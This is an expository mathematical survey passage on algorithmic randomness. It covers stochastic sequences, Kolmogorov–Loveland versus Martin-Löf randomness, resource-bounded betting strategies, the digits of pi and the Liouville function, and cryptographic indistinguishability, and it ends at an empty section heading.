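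### How short a description can be

We can also compare these conditions by the length of the programs needed to produce a sequence. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(w)$ of a string $w$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For a computable sequence, a fixed program computes any term from its position. To print the first $n$ terms, we only need to add $n$ to this program, which takes a small multiple of $\log n$ bits.

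In the table, $f$ is any computable function that never decreases and is unbounded, however slowly it grows. The bounds for large $n$ hold for all $n$ past some point that depends on the sequence.

| Condition | Program length for the first $n$ terms |
|---|---|
| Church stochastic | as little as $f(n)$ bits for some sequences, if the program receives the position as input |
| MWC stochastic | as little as $f(n) \log n$ for some sequences, but never within a constant multiple of $\log n$ throughout |
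| KL stochastic, frequency 1/2 | at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for large $n$, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ |
| Martin-Löf random | at least $n - c$ for every $n$, for some constant $c$ |

Merkle established the bounds for left-to-right rules in *The complexity of stochastic sequences* (2008). They mean that a sequence can pass all of Church's rules and be barely more complicated than a computable one. Kolmogorov expected the same of his own definition, and conjectured that some KL stochastic sequence has prefixes of complexity at most a constant times $\log n$. Andrei Muchnik refuted this by showing that a KL stochastic sequence has infinitely many prefixes that are nearly incompressible. Merkle and colleagues extended the result to all long prefixes:

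$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{K(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n)}{n} = 1.$$

Their proof uses compression to construct a betting strategy, then converts that strategy into a selection rule. A gambler starts with capital 1 and sets aside $2^{-0.9|w|}$ for each string $w$ in a set of strings that programs can compress to 90% of their length. These shares add up to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another. The gambler bets each share on the successive terms of its string $w$, doubling the share with each term that matches. If the sequence begins with $w$, the gambler's capital reaches at least $2^{0.1|w|}$.

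Next, we round the fraction of capital that the gambler stakes on each term down to one of 29 levels. For each level and each outcome, one rule selects the terms on which the gambler bets at that level on that outcome. If the gambler wins this much, at least one of these 58 rules must select at least 0.086% of the terms, with the shares of ones and zeros among them differing by at least 0.086 percentage points. This bias is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the strings get longer.

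The rule still needs a way to find the strings to bet on. An algorithm can find compressible strings by running all programs side by side, but it cannot determine when it has found all those of a given length. Because the rule can read terms in any order, it can split the sequence into two halves and read ahead in one until it meets a compressible stretch. It uses the time this takes as the length of its search before selecting from the other half. If both halves have infinitely many compressible prefixes, one of them gives a long enough search time infinitely often. At least one half of a KL stochastic sequence must therefore be nearly incompressible, and repeating the argument on smaller and smaller parts gives the result for the whole sequence.

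### Betting in any order

Muchnik, Alexei Semenov and Vladimir Uspensky combined Kolmogorov's free choice of order with Ville's martingales in 1998. Their gambler repeatedly picks an unread position, stakes some or none of the capital on the term there, and then reads it. A sequence is *KL-random* if no computable strategy of this kind makes unlimited gains on it. Anyone who can select a biased subsequence can also win by betting on it, so KL-random sequences are KL stochastic. Some KL stochastic sequences, such as tosses of the fading coins, are not KL-random.

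Every Martin-Löf random sequence is KL-random. Take a betting strategy that starts with capital 1, and let $U_m$ be the set of sequences on which its capital ever exceeds $2^m$. Because the odds are fair, $U_m$ has probability at most $2^{-m}$, and an algorithm can list the finite sets of results that push the capital past $2^m$. The sets $U_m$ therefore form a Martin-Löf test. Any sequence on which the strategy wins without limit is in every $U_m$, so it fails the test.

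Two KL strategies can't always be merged into one. Left-to-right strategies can be merged by splitting the capital between them, but when strategies read in different orders, one may need to read a term before the other has bet on it, and no bet is allowed on a term that has already been read. Merkle and colleagues illustrate this with sequences for which an algorithm can list the positions of the ones, though perhaps not in order, such as the sequence that marks which programs eventually stop. On every such sequence, at least one of two strategies wins. The first reads from left to right and always stakes two thirds of its capital on "zero", which wins if ones are rare enough. The second divides its capital among all listing algorithms, waits for one of them to list a position, and bets on a "one" there.

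No single KL strategy wins on all these sequences, because an algorithm can simulate the strategy and list the next position whenever the strategy does not bet on "one", so that the strategy loses every bet it makes. A reasoner who must commit to one order of investigation can't hedge by following several orders at once.

If a computable strategy eventually reads every position of every sequence, choosing the order gives it no advantage, because a left-to-right gambler can win wherever it does. This follows from work by Harry Buhrman and colleagues. The gambler averages the strategy's capital over all possible values of the terms that lie ahead. This averaging can take exponentially long, so the order may matter more under a polynomial time limit. KL strategies get their extra power from being able to put off some terms indefinitely.

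### Almost Martin-Löf random

For nearly three decades nobody knew whether KL-randomness and Martin-Löf randomness were the same. The question bore on Claus-Peter Schnorr's objection to Martin-Löf's definition. Schnorr showed that the definition corresponds to betting strategies whose capital an algorithm can only approximate from below, without ever knowing how close the approximation is. Such strategies are a strange standard for unpredictability, because a gambler using one may be unable to compute how much money they have. If computable strategies that can bet on the bits in any order defined the same sequences as random, the objection would lose its force.

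The best evidence that KL-randomness and Martin-Löf randomness might coincide was the splitting theorem of Merkle and colleagues. Whenever a computable rule splits the positions of a KL-random sequence into two infinite sets, such as odd and even, at least one of the two resulting subsequences is Martin-Löf random.

To see why, suppose that each half fails a Martin-Löf test. For each level $n$, let $f_0(n)$ be the number of strings that the algorithm for one test lists before it reaches a prefix of its half, and define $f_1(n)$ in the same way for the other half. At least one of these functions, say $f_0$, is greater than or equal to the other for infinitely many $n$. A gambler can read the corresponding half without betting until they find $f_0(n)$, and then list that many strings of the other test, using one half as a clock for the other as in the proof about compressible prefixes. The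 list is finite and has a known total probability, and for infinitely many $n$ it contains a prefix of the unread half. The gambler can therefore bet on the strings in the list at fair odds and win without limit, so the whole sequence is not KL-random.

Repeated splitting shows that, for any proportion below 1, a KL-random sequence is Martin-Löf random on some computable set containing at least that proportion of the positions. Ten halvings cover about 99.9% of the positions.

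A sequence can fail to be random even if every computable part that leaves out infinitely many positions is random. Merkle and colleagues built an example by dividing the positions into intervals and making the last term of each interval a parity check, so that every interval contains an even number of ones. They also arranged that any infinite set of positions that an algorithm can list meets almost every interval. Someone who sees only a computable part of this sequence, with infinitely many positions left out, therefore misses at least one term in almost every interval, and what they see is Martin-Löf random and has even stronger randomness properties. But a gambler who sees the whole sequence from left to right can win. They don't know where the intervals end, but each end has only a few candidates, and by doubling the stake after each loss they gain $1/k$ on the $k$-th interval, so their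 total gain, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, grows without bound.

*Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) reports that most researchers suspected the two notions of randomness were different, and calls the question difficult. Tomislav Petrović spent several years studying what KL strategies can't do. *Betting strategies with bounded splits* (2022) shows that no pair of these strategies can win on every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random if both bet on sufficiently few positions or both bet on sufficiently many.

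For several more general kinds of betting, researchers had shown equality with Martin-Löf randomness by finding a finite team of strategies such that, on every sequence in a small enough listable set, at least one strategy earns any required amount. Petrović (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland betting strategies lose the Betting game on open sets*, proved that no finite team of KL strategies can do this. The theorem rules out the usual method of proving equality for KL randomness, but it doesn't produce a KL-random sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test.

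*How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, October 2026) found that the gap disappears if the sequence is first recoded. The code puts each term at a position that depends on all the terms before it. If a sequence begins $1, 0, 1$, its first four terms go at positions 1, 3, 5 and 13. If it began with 0, its second term would go at position 2. Unused positions can hold anything. Whenever the original sequence is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of two fixed computable KL strategies wins on the coded sequence, however the unused positions are filled.

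The code helps because the two possible continuations after any term occupy different positions. A strategy can skip a term, check whether the positions further along one continuation match a string on the Martin-Löf test's list, and then go back and bet on the skipped term. If this goes wrong, the other strategy's bets are set up to profit. Petrović also proved that no computable code makes this work for left-to-right strategies, even partial ones. Schnorr's objection is weaker because computable betting can detect every failure of Martin-Löf randomness if the gambler gets the sequence in a suitable code.

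### A pattern that no gambler can use

Without the code, computable betting fails to detect some sequences that are not Martin-Löf random. Liu and Meng (2026) proved this in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, published in November, by constructing a KL-random sequence that is not Martin-Löf random. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra helped with the construction. Earlier surveys list the question as open.

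They start from the difference between checking a pattern and betting on it. For example, if three fair bits $x_a, x_b, x_c$ must have an even sum, any two of them are independent coin tosses, but together they determine the third. A test can check the sum after all three values are known. A gambler can read two of the bits without betting and then double their capital by betting on the third, but only if they know which three positions belong together before reading the last one.

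The full construction has infinitely many separate blocks of positions. On each block, Liu and Meng impose a system of $r$ independent parity equations, where $r$ is the *rank* of the system, and choose a solution at random. They fill every other position by tossing a fair coin. Fair coin tosses would satisfy all $r$ equations with probability $2^{-r}$, which is very small when $r$ is large.

To catch these sequences, a Martin-Löf test doesn't need to know which systems were used. At level $m$ it runs all programs, and whenever a program of length $d$ outputs a system of rank at least $2d + m + 1$, it adds the sequences that satisfy that system. There are at most $2^d$ programs of length $d$, so the total probability is at most

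$$\sum_{d \ge 0} 2^d \cdot 2^{-(2d+m+1)} = 2^{-m}.$$

At level 1, for example, a 100-bit program must produce at least 202 equations. Liu and Meng choose every block so that its system has a program short enough for its rank. All their sequences therefore fail this one fixed test.

A gambler has to find the blocks in time, so Liu and Meng hide them by choosing each block from a long list of candidates. For rank $r$ they start with a pool of $r^8$ positions. Each candidate consists of $r^2$ positions from the pool and a system of $r$ equations on them, and there are $r^{24}$ candidates. With $r = 1{,}000$, the pool has $10^{24}$ positions and each candidate uses a million of them. Naming one of the $10^{72}$ candidates takes only about 240 bits, so the description can be short, yet each position belongs to at most two in every $10^{18}$ candidates.

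This sparsity limits what a gambler can stake in the right place. Liu and Meng first replace each betting strategy with a more cautious one that still wins wherever the original did. The squares of the fractions of capital that the cautious strategy stakes add up to at most 1/2. Over a pool of $M$ positions, the fractions themselves can then add up to at most $\sqrt{M/2}$. A candidate has $r^2$ positions, and each position belongs to at most a fraction $2r^2/M$ of the candidates, so the average total staked on a candidate is at most

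$$\frac{2r^2}{M}\sqrt{\frac{M}{2}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{r^2},$$

since $M = r^8$. For $r = 1{,}000$ this is less than two millionths of the capital. Some candidates must do at least as well as the average, and Liu and Meng choose one that works against the first $j$ strategies at once when they set up the $j$-th block.

Most terms within a block are still fair tosses when the gambler reaches them. A term is forced only if the equations and the answers so far leave it one possible value, which usually happens only after the gambler has read most of the block. If the fractions staked on forced terms are $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$, then winning all of those bets multiplies the capital by at most

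$$(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)(1 + a_3)\cdots \le e^{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + \cdots}.$$

Liu and Meng show that this sum is finite with probability 1. The main difficulty is that forced answers can change where a strategy looks next, so an average calculated for fair tosses might no longer apply. They therefore choose each pool so that every strategy under consideration will probably either read all of it or leave a fixed share unread. A strategy that leaves that much unread will rarely meet a forced term. The cautious strategies' winnings on the fair tosses are also bounded, so with probability 1 no computable strategy makes unlimited gains.

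Although each block has a short description, no algorithm can list the blocks one after another. If one could, a gambler would use it to find a forced term in every block and double their capital each time.

For a computable reasoner, the right probability for the terms of such a sequence is one half. Every computable selection, in any order, gives that frequency, and nobody can profit without limit by quoting a different number. Someone who knew the equations would give many terms a probability of 0 or 1 after reading enough of a block, and they would be right too. The computable reasoner is in the same position as someone betting on a remote digit of pi, except that unlimited computing time would not remove the obstacle. A standard for justified probabilities therefore doesn't need to require Martin-Löf randomness, which excludes sequences because of patterns that a reasoner can confirm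 afterwards but can't use to improve its bets in the long run.

However, "in the long run" still allows large winnings, because the bound on a gambler's winnings can differ for every strategy and can be enormous. A strategy whose program contains the equations of one block of rank 1,000 can double its capital a thousand times on that block before its advantage runs out.

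## 1971 to 2020: selection under a time limit

Pi fails Church's test because the test sets no time limit on selection rules, so a rule can compute the next digit before deciding whether to select it. In 1971 Claus-Peter Schnorr briefly considered gamblers who have only polynomial time to choose their bets, and later authors put the same limit on selection rules.

Let $t(n)$ be a time limit. A selection rule runs in time $t(n)$ if, given the first $n-1$ terms, it takes at most $t(n)$ steps to decide whether to select the $n$-th. A sequence is *$t(n)$-stochastic* with frequency $p$ if, for every such rule that selects infinitely many terms, the frequency of ones among the selected terms approaches $p$. It is *polynomial-time stochastic* if this holds for every polynomial $t(n)$. A longer time limit allows more rules, so fewer sequences are $t(n)$-stochastic.

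If an algorithm can compute the $n$-th term within the limit, a rule can use it to select only the ones, and the sequence fails unless it eventually settles into all ones or all zeros. The terms of a stochastic sequence must therefore take longer to compute than the limit allows, but that alone doesn't make a sequence stochastic. Inserting a 0 after every term of a sequence that is very hard to compute leaves it just as hard to compute, yet a rule that selects every second position selects only zeros.

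Early versions used simpler rules. *Sub-computable bounded randomness*, by Buss, Cenzer and Remmel, describes one by Wilber, who required a set of whole numbers to agree with every polynomial-time set on exactly half of all numbers. Wilber's rules depend only on a term's position. In *Resource-bounded balanced genericity, stochasticity and weak randomness* (1996), Ambos-Spies, Mayordomo and colleagues studied the time-limited form of Church's full definition, in which the rule can also use the earlier terms.

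### Selectors and gamblers with equal time

In *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences*, Ko (1986) gave polynomial-time versions of three definitions of randomness: Martin-Löf's tests, Kolmogorov complexity and von Mises's collectives. With no limit on computation, the first two define the same random sequences. Ko proved that they still agree when memory is limited, but left the question open for polynomial time and gave evidence that it would be hard to settle. Ko's version of collectives was weaker than the other two under either limit.

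Ambos-Spies and colleagues proved that $t(n)$-stochasticity, which is defined by selection, is the same as randomness against a restricted class of betting strategies they call simple martingales. It is strictly weaker than randomness against all martingales with the same time limit. The *Logic Blog 2013* (2014) states the matching result without a time limit, which is that a sequence is Church stochastic exactly when no computable betting strategy with only finitely many betting factors can win on it.

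To see why, imagine a gambler who stakes 10% of their capital on every bet. One win and one loss together multiply the capital by $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so the gambler has to win about 52.5% of the bets to break even. On a stochastic sequence with frequency 1/2, their share of wins tends to 50%, so the capital shrinks towards zero. A gambler who switches among finitely many fractions does no better, because we can treat the bets at each fraction as a separate selection. Conversely, if a rule selects terms whose share of ones keeps returning to 51% or more, a gambler who stakes 1% of their capital on a one at each selected term makes unlimited gains.

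A gambler who can stake ever smaller fractions of their capital can win where selection rules fail. There are only countably many polynomial-time rules, so Ville's theorem gives a sequence that passes all of them and whose ones never fall behind its zeros. A gambler who stakes one unit on "one" at every term wins without limit on this sequence, and the strategy takes very little time to compute. Call a sequence *polynomial-time random* if no polynomial-time martingale wins without limit on it. Every such sequence is polynomial-time stochastic with frequency 1/2, but the converse is false, since Ville's sequence is stochastic but not random. In the 1996 thesis *Randomness and Complexity*, Wang proved that polynomial-time random sequences also obey the law of the iterated logarithm, which Ville's sequences violate.

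The definition above follows Jack Lutz, who built a theory of time-limited betting around 1990. Wang compared it with several others. Under a weaker version, named after Stuart Kurtz, a sequence fails only if a gambler's capital also stays above a rising threshold that can be computed quickly in advance. More sequences pass this test in general, but Wang proved that for polynomial time the two definitions agree on computable sequences. They agree because an algorithm can spend $n$ steps replaying the sequence and the bets, then use the winnings found so far as the threshold for position $n$. This threshold rises, though it may do so extremely slowly.

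The truth values of uncomputed facts form computable sequences, so the distinction matters for them only if we also limit how long the gambler may take to win. Buss and colleagues set this limit with the *primitive recursive* functions, which include the usual fast-growing functions, such as towers of powers. They built a computable sequence that isn't even stochastic, yet no primitive recursive gambler wins on it by a primitive recursive deadline. A bias can therefore persist forever but appear too late for any of these gamblers to win by such a deadline.

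By a theorem in the *Logic Blog 2013*, the binary digits of a real number $z$ are polynomial-time random exactly when every nondecreasing function computable in polynomial time has a derivative at $z$. *Resource bounded randomness and its applications* (Stull, 2020) surveys this and other links between randomness and the rest of mathematics.

### A computable sequence that beats every bettor

With no time limit, the only computable sequences that pass Church's test are those that eventually become all ones or all zeros. With a polynomial time limit, others can pass too, and we can build one without any unproved assumption. We list all the polynomial-time bettors and divide a common fund among them, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. At each step, we total their stakes on 1 and on 0, then write the digit with less money on it, or 0 if the amounts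 are equal, so the fund as a whole never grows.

Suppose the fund is 128 and the first three bettors follow simple strategies. Bettor A has 64 and always stakes half of its capital on "one". Bettor B has 32 and always stakes half on "zero". Bettor C has 16 and, from the second term on, stakes half on a change from the previous term. The remaining 16 belongs to bettors who have not started yet.

| Step | Staked on "one" | Staked on "zero" | Term | A | B | C | Total |
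|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 32 | 48 | 16 | 96 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 16 | 72 | 8 | 96 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 1 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 72 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 1 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 27 | 9 | 54 |

B more than doubles its money in the first two steps, but it can never have more than the 128 in the fund, four times its starting capital. Similarly, the $k$-th bettor can never have more than $2^k$ times its starting capital, so every bettor's winnings are limited.

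After step 5, each of the three has exactly 9/16 of what it had after step 1, and the last term is again 0. On their own, these bettors would therefore produce $0, 0, 1, 1$ forever. A fourth bettor, D, could exploit this by always betting on the opposite of the term two places back. Let D join at step 9 with its share of 8. The other three have 3.375 more on "one" than on "zero", so without D the next term would be 0. D stakes 4 on "zero", which is more than that difference, so the construction writes 1 and the pattern breaks.

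No algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so to make the full list computable, we pair every program with every time limit of the form $k(n^k + 1)$. A program that exceeds its limit places no bet. Each bettor waits to join until there is enough time to simulate it. This delay is harmless because a strategy whose winnings grow without bound will still win without bound if it misses the first billion terms.

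Nies and Stephan (2017), in *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations*, show that for any reasonable time limit that grows faster than every polynomial, such as $n^{\log n}$, there is a polynomial-time random sequence whose $n$-th term can be computed within that limit. Ko's 1986 example needed doubly exponential time. The program for such a sequence can be short, but it is too slow for a polynomial-time rule to run.

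The method works for other frequencies too. If the bets are fair for a coin with probability $p$ of a one, and $L$ is the size of the fund after the string $w$, then

$$L(w) = (1-p)\,L(w0) + p\,L(w1).$$

The two possible next values average to the present one, so at least one of them is no larger than the present value, and the construction writes the term that leads to it. With $p = 1/4$, it produces a computable sequence in which a quarter of the terms are ones and no polynomial-time rule can select a subsequence with a different limiting frequency. A reasoner limited to polynomial time should give each term a 0.25 probability of being one, even though an algorithm can compute every term. This proves that the criterion can apply to uncomputed facts, but it is much harder to establish whether it applies to any that mathematicians already cared about.

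### Steps per position or per digit of the position

Pudlák (2012), in *Randomness, pseudorandomness and models of arithmetic*, distinguishes two ways to set the time limit. In Schnorr's approach, the test receives all the earlier terms and has time polynomial in the position $n$. In complexity theory and cryptography, the test usually receives only $n$ in binary and has time polynomial in the length of $n$, which is about $\log n$. That is too little time to read all the earlier terms, though a more generous definition could let the test look some of them up.

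Pudlák works on the shorter scale and writes the terms as $+1$ and $-1$. He calls a sequence $s$ pseudorandom if its terms are easy to check when someone supplies suitable evidence, and if

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{f(0)s(0) + f(1)s(1) + \dots + f(n-1)s(n-1)}{n} = 0$$

for every function $f$ with values $+1$ and $-1$ that runs in polynomial time. This means that no fast guess at the terms is right more or less than half the time in the long run.

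A natural candidate is the Liouville function $\lambda(n)$, which is $+1$ if $n$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For example, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three prime factors, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. Known methods for factoring large numbers are slow, but checking a factorization is fast. If $f$ is always 1, the limit above is equivalent to the prime number theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the much stronger claim that the sum grows more slowly than $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Ben Green proved the limit for every $f$ that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute.

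A proof for all polynomial-time $f$ would be a much bigger result because, as Pudlák points out, the existence of any sequence that is pseudorandom in this sense implies $P \neq NP$, so some problems with easily checked answers would have no fast method of solution. If factoring is hard even for algorithms that toss coins, such sequences exist, but this doesn't prove that $\lambda$ is one of them. The diagonal construction avoids this difficulty because its terms don't have to be easy to check.

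Even if $\lambda$ meets Pudlák's condition, it is not stochastic. Every perfect square has an even number of prime factors, so $\lambda(n^2) = 1$, and a rule can quickly recognise squares and select only those. Squares barely affect Pudlák's average, because only a thousand of the first million positive integers are squares, but stochasticity applies to every infinite selection, however sparse. Rules that may look up earlier terms can also predict the value at every even position, since $\lambda(2n) = -\lambda(n)$. Anyone giving a probability for $\lambda(N)$ should first check whether $N$ is a square, so stochasticity, the stricter condition, is the better guide here.

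Pudlák also gives a literal meaning to the probability that a fixed statement is true. He constructs a collection of models of arithmetic, which are number systems that satisfy all the true statements of ordinary arithmetic but also contain infinitely large numbers. All of them share one such number, $\iota$. For every pseudorandom sequence $s$, the statement $s(\iota) = 1$ is true in exactly half of the models, under a suitable probability distribution. A version for other frequencies $p$ gives probability $p$. However, any statement about an ordinary number has the same truth value in every model, so the theorem gives a statement about a particular digit of pi only probability 0 or 1. Pudlák calls the result weak because it covers only $\iota$ and a few numbers related to it.

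### What it takes to compute a digit of pi

The best methods for computing pi produce the first $n$ digits together in about $n$ steps times a small power of $\log n$. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula, which he published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, that makes it possible to compute a digit without the earlier ones:

$$\pi = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{16^k}\left(\frac{4}{8k+1} - \frac{2}{8k+4} - \frac{1}{8k+5} - \frac{1}{8k+6}\right).$$

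To find the base-16 digits after position $d$, we multiply the series for $\pi$ by $16^d$ and keep only the fractional part. For $k \le d$, the first fraction becomes $4 \times 16^{d-k}/(8k+1)$, and only the remainder of $16^{d-k}$ on division by $8k+1$ affects the fractional part. Repeated squaring finds this remainder quickly and keeps the numbers small. For the millionth digit, there are about a million values of $k$, and each remainder takes about 20 squarings. Each base-16 digit gives four binary digits.

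This saves a great deal of memory, but it still takes slightly more than $n$ steps to reach the $n$-th digit. These running times determine which limits exclude pi:

| Time for the decision on digit $n$ | Are pi's binary digits stochastic? |
|---|---|
| $n^2$, or even $n^{1.01}$ | No, because a rule can compute the digit |
| $\sqrt{n}$, with look-up of earlier digits | Possibly, but nobody has proved it |
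| Polynomial in the length of $n$ | Possibly, but nobody has proved it |

Pi is not polynomial-time stochastic in the sense of Schnorr and Ambos-Spies, who set the time limit as a function of a digit's position $n$. A left-to-right rule needs about $n$ steps to read the earlier digits, so almost any workable limit under their definition keeps pi from being stochastic. Justifying a probability of one half for pi's remote digits therefore requires limits below $n$.

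Mathematicians have proved almost nothing about how often each digit of pi occurs. Because pi is irrational, both binary digits appear infinitely often, but nobody has proved that either has a limiting frequency. In base ten, nobody has proved that any particular digit, such as 7, appears infinitely often. Doron Zeilberger and Wadim Zudilin's 2020 bound on how closely fractions can approximate pi implies that, for large enough $n$, a run of equal binary digits starting at position $n$ has length at most about $6.1n$. If runs even a tenth that long kept occurring, the frequency of each binary digit couldn't settle at one half.

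Proving that pi is stochastic on the shorter scale would require more than proving that it is normal. Chee Yap showed in 2010 that memory proportional to $\log n$ is enough to compute the $n$-th binary digit. If $P = PSPACE$, meaning that every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time, then a rule could compute the digit in time polynomial in the length of $n$ and select only the positions where it is one. A proof that pi is stochastic under this limit would therefore also prove that $P \neq PSPACE$. The evidence for a probability of one half is that people have looked for patterns in trillions of digits and found none.

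### Betting in any order, with deadlines

In *A generalization of resource-bounded measure* (2000), Buhrman, van Melkebeek and colleagues put a time limit on gamblers who can bet in any order, like those in the definition of KL-randomness, and called the resulting strategies *betting games*.

They work with sets of binary strings, where each question is whether a given string belongs to the set. Listing the strings by length turns the set into a sequence. The string at position $N$ has a length $n$ of about $\log_2 N$, so $2^{cn}$ steps is about $N^c$. Time exponential in a string's length is therefore polynomial in its position, and much of this literature uses "exponential time" for what Schnorr would have called "polynomial time".

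Buhrman and colleagues use deadlines to define the running time of a game that never has to stop. A game runs in time $t(n)$ if it makes all its queries about strings of length $n$ within its first $t(n)$ steps. It may skip a string, but it can't come back to it after the deadline. KL strategies without a time limit get their extra power from being able to put off some terms indefinitely, so these deadlines remove much of that power.

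The remaining difference is that a betting game can look ahead. In an *autoreducible* set, a fast algorithm can work out whether a string $x$ belongs to the set from the answers for other strings, some of which may be longer than $x$. A betting game can read those answers without betting, work out the answer for $x$, and then bet everything on it. By dividing its capital among all such algorithms, a single game can win on every autoreducible set. A gambler who takes the strings in order has to bet on $x$ before seeing the longer ones.

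A left-to-right gambler can imitate a betting game by averaging over the answers still ahead, but the averaging may take exponential time. Buhrman and colleagues proved that a random sample of those answers is enough, and that sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators could supply the sample without real coin tosses. If such generators exist, choosing the order of bets gives no advantage under these time limits. In *Probabilistic Martingales and BPTIME Classes* (1998), Regan and Sivakumar let the gambler toss coins and showed that such gamblers can simulate betting games.

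Proving without assumptions that the order gives no advantage would also prove that the classes BPP and EXP differ, which would have been a major breakthrough in 2000. BPP is the class of problems that an algorithm with coin tosses can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and EXP is the class solvable in time $2^{q(n)}$ for some polynomial $q$.

The hardest problems in EXP, called EXP-complete, are all autoreducible, so one betting game wins on all of them. Suppose that some left-to-right gambler could also win on all of them. Eric Allender and Martin Strauss had already found a left-to-right gambler that wins on every set whose answers wouldn't let a fast algorithm solve all of BPP. If BPP equalled EXP, every set in EXP would either be EXP-complete or be one on which their gambler wins, so a gambler that split its capital between the two strategies would win on all of EXP.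 But the diagonal construction gives a set in EXP on which that gambler does not win. So if a left-to-right gambler can win on all the EXP-complete problems, BPP differs from EXP.

The same argument shows that if any two time-limited betting games can be merged into one, then BPP differs from EXP, so proving that they can be merged is at least as hard as separating the two classes. Without a time limit, some pairs of KL strategies can't be merged.

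The averaging method shows that some computable sequences withstand all these games. It replaces each betting game whose time limit is polynomial in the position with a much slower imitation that bets on the terms from left to right. It then puts the imitations into a common fund and, as before, gives each term the value on which the fund has bet less money. The resulting sequence is computable, though in more than exponential time, and none of the original games wins on it. It is therefore stochastic for selection rules that can examine terms in any order under the same time limits, because a successful rule would give a successful betting game.

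### When reordering gives the game away

Without a time limit, computable rearrangement preserves KL stochasticity. Nies and Stephan found that it can destroy polynomial-time randomness. Suppose the term at position $m$ takes $2^m$ steps to compute. A polynomial-time gambler can't compute it there, but can if we move it to position $2^m$, because the time limit grows with the position. Nies and Stephan constructed a polynomial-time random sequence for which a rearrangement of this kind creates infinitely many predictable terms. A rule can select only the ones among these terms, or only the zeros, so the new sequence isn't even stochastic.

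This would be easy to exploit with mathematical questions, because moving a hard question further down the list gives everyone more time for it. A fair comparison has to exclude rearrangements that move the term at position $m$ beyond position $p(m)$, where $p$ is some fixed polynomial.

Even then, whether randomness survives depends on unsolved questions about computation. Nies and Stephan first assume that coin tosses are very powerful, so that BPP contains every problem solvable in time $n^{\log n}$, or in some other time that grows faster than all polynomials. They build a sequence that alternates between two kinds of term:

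$$B, A, B, A, B, A, \dots$$

The $B$ terms are so hard to predict that they can stand in for coin tosses. Each $A$ term is the value that would make a powerful bettor lose, as in the diagonal construction. By assumption, an algorithm with coin tosses can compute the $A$ terms in polynomial time, but it may need far more tosses than there are earlier $B$ terms. If it needs $n^2$ tosses for the $n$th $A$ term, it needs 10,000 for the hundredth, when only about a hundred $B$ terms have appeared.

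The sequence can be rearranged so that a fresh block of $n^2$ $B$ terms comes before the $n$-th $A$ term. A gambler can then read the block without betting, use it as coin tosses to compute the $A$ term, and stake half of its capital on the result. All but finitely many of these bets win, and each win multiplies the capital by 1.5. The original order was polynomial-time random, but the new order isn't even stochastic, although the rearrangement and its inverse are both easy to compute. The $B$ terms have no connection to the $A$ terms and help only by supplying unpredictable bits, which mathematical facts could also provide.

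Under the opposite assumption, that $P = PSPACE$, Nies and Stephan proved that every rearrangement without excessive postponement preserves polynomial-time randomness. Averaging over unseen terms needs only polynomial memory, so under this assumption a gambler can do it in polynomial time.

Most complexity theorists expect both assumptions to be false, so neither theorem covers the case they consider likely. The sampling argument of Buhrman and colleagues covers that case if some pseudorandom generators can resist circuits of exponential size. In 2000, however, they described the existence of such generators as more controversial than that of weaker ones. Nies and Stephan (2018) ended a talk on their results by asking whether $P = PP$ would be enough to make rearrangement safe. PP is the class of problems decided by whether more than half of an algorithm's possible coin-toss runs accept.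 Counting runs this way is close to the averaging the gambler has to do.

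## From 1982: computational indistinguishability

Cryptographers also need bits that nobody can work out in time, but they study strings drawn at random, whereas the theory of stochasticity studies one infinite sequence. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined encryption as secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing power cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. Andrew Yao soon extended this notion of indistinguishability to any two probability distributions.

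Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, explain the idea with a coin toss. A player bets on the coin while it is spinning in the air. Its motion already determines how it will land, so in principle the player could solve the equations of motion and win. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before the player can start. A powerful computer that photographs the coin and calculates its path might let the player win 51% of the time. Blum and Micali conclude that an event's randomness is relative to a model of computation and an amount of computing resources.

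Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, also holds that randomness depends on the observer and is not a property of the object. An event that public information fully determines can still be random for an observer, such as the bettor on a remote digit of pi, who can't process that information.

### Telling two distributions apart

For each size $n$, let $X_n$ and $Y_n$ be random strings whose length is polynomial in $n$. A *distinguisher* $D$ is an algorithm that reads one string and outputs 1 or 0, perhaps after tossing coins of its own. Its *advantage* is

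$$\bigl|\Pr[D(X_n) = 1] - \Pr[D(Y_n) = 1]\bigr|.$$

An advantage is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial $p$, it is below $1/p(n)$ for all large enough $n$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. The two families are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time distinguisher has a negligible advantage. The family $X_n$ is *pseudorandom* if it is computationally indistinguishable from a family $Y_n$ of fair coin tosses.

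Suppose $X_n$ is $n - 1$ fair tosses followed by a bit that makes the number of ones even. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the number of ones is even outputs 1 all the time on $X_n$ and half the time on $n$ fair tosses. Its advantage is 1/2, so $X_n$ is not pseudorandom.

### A settled bit that nobody can guess

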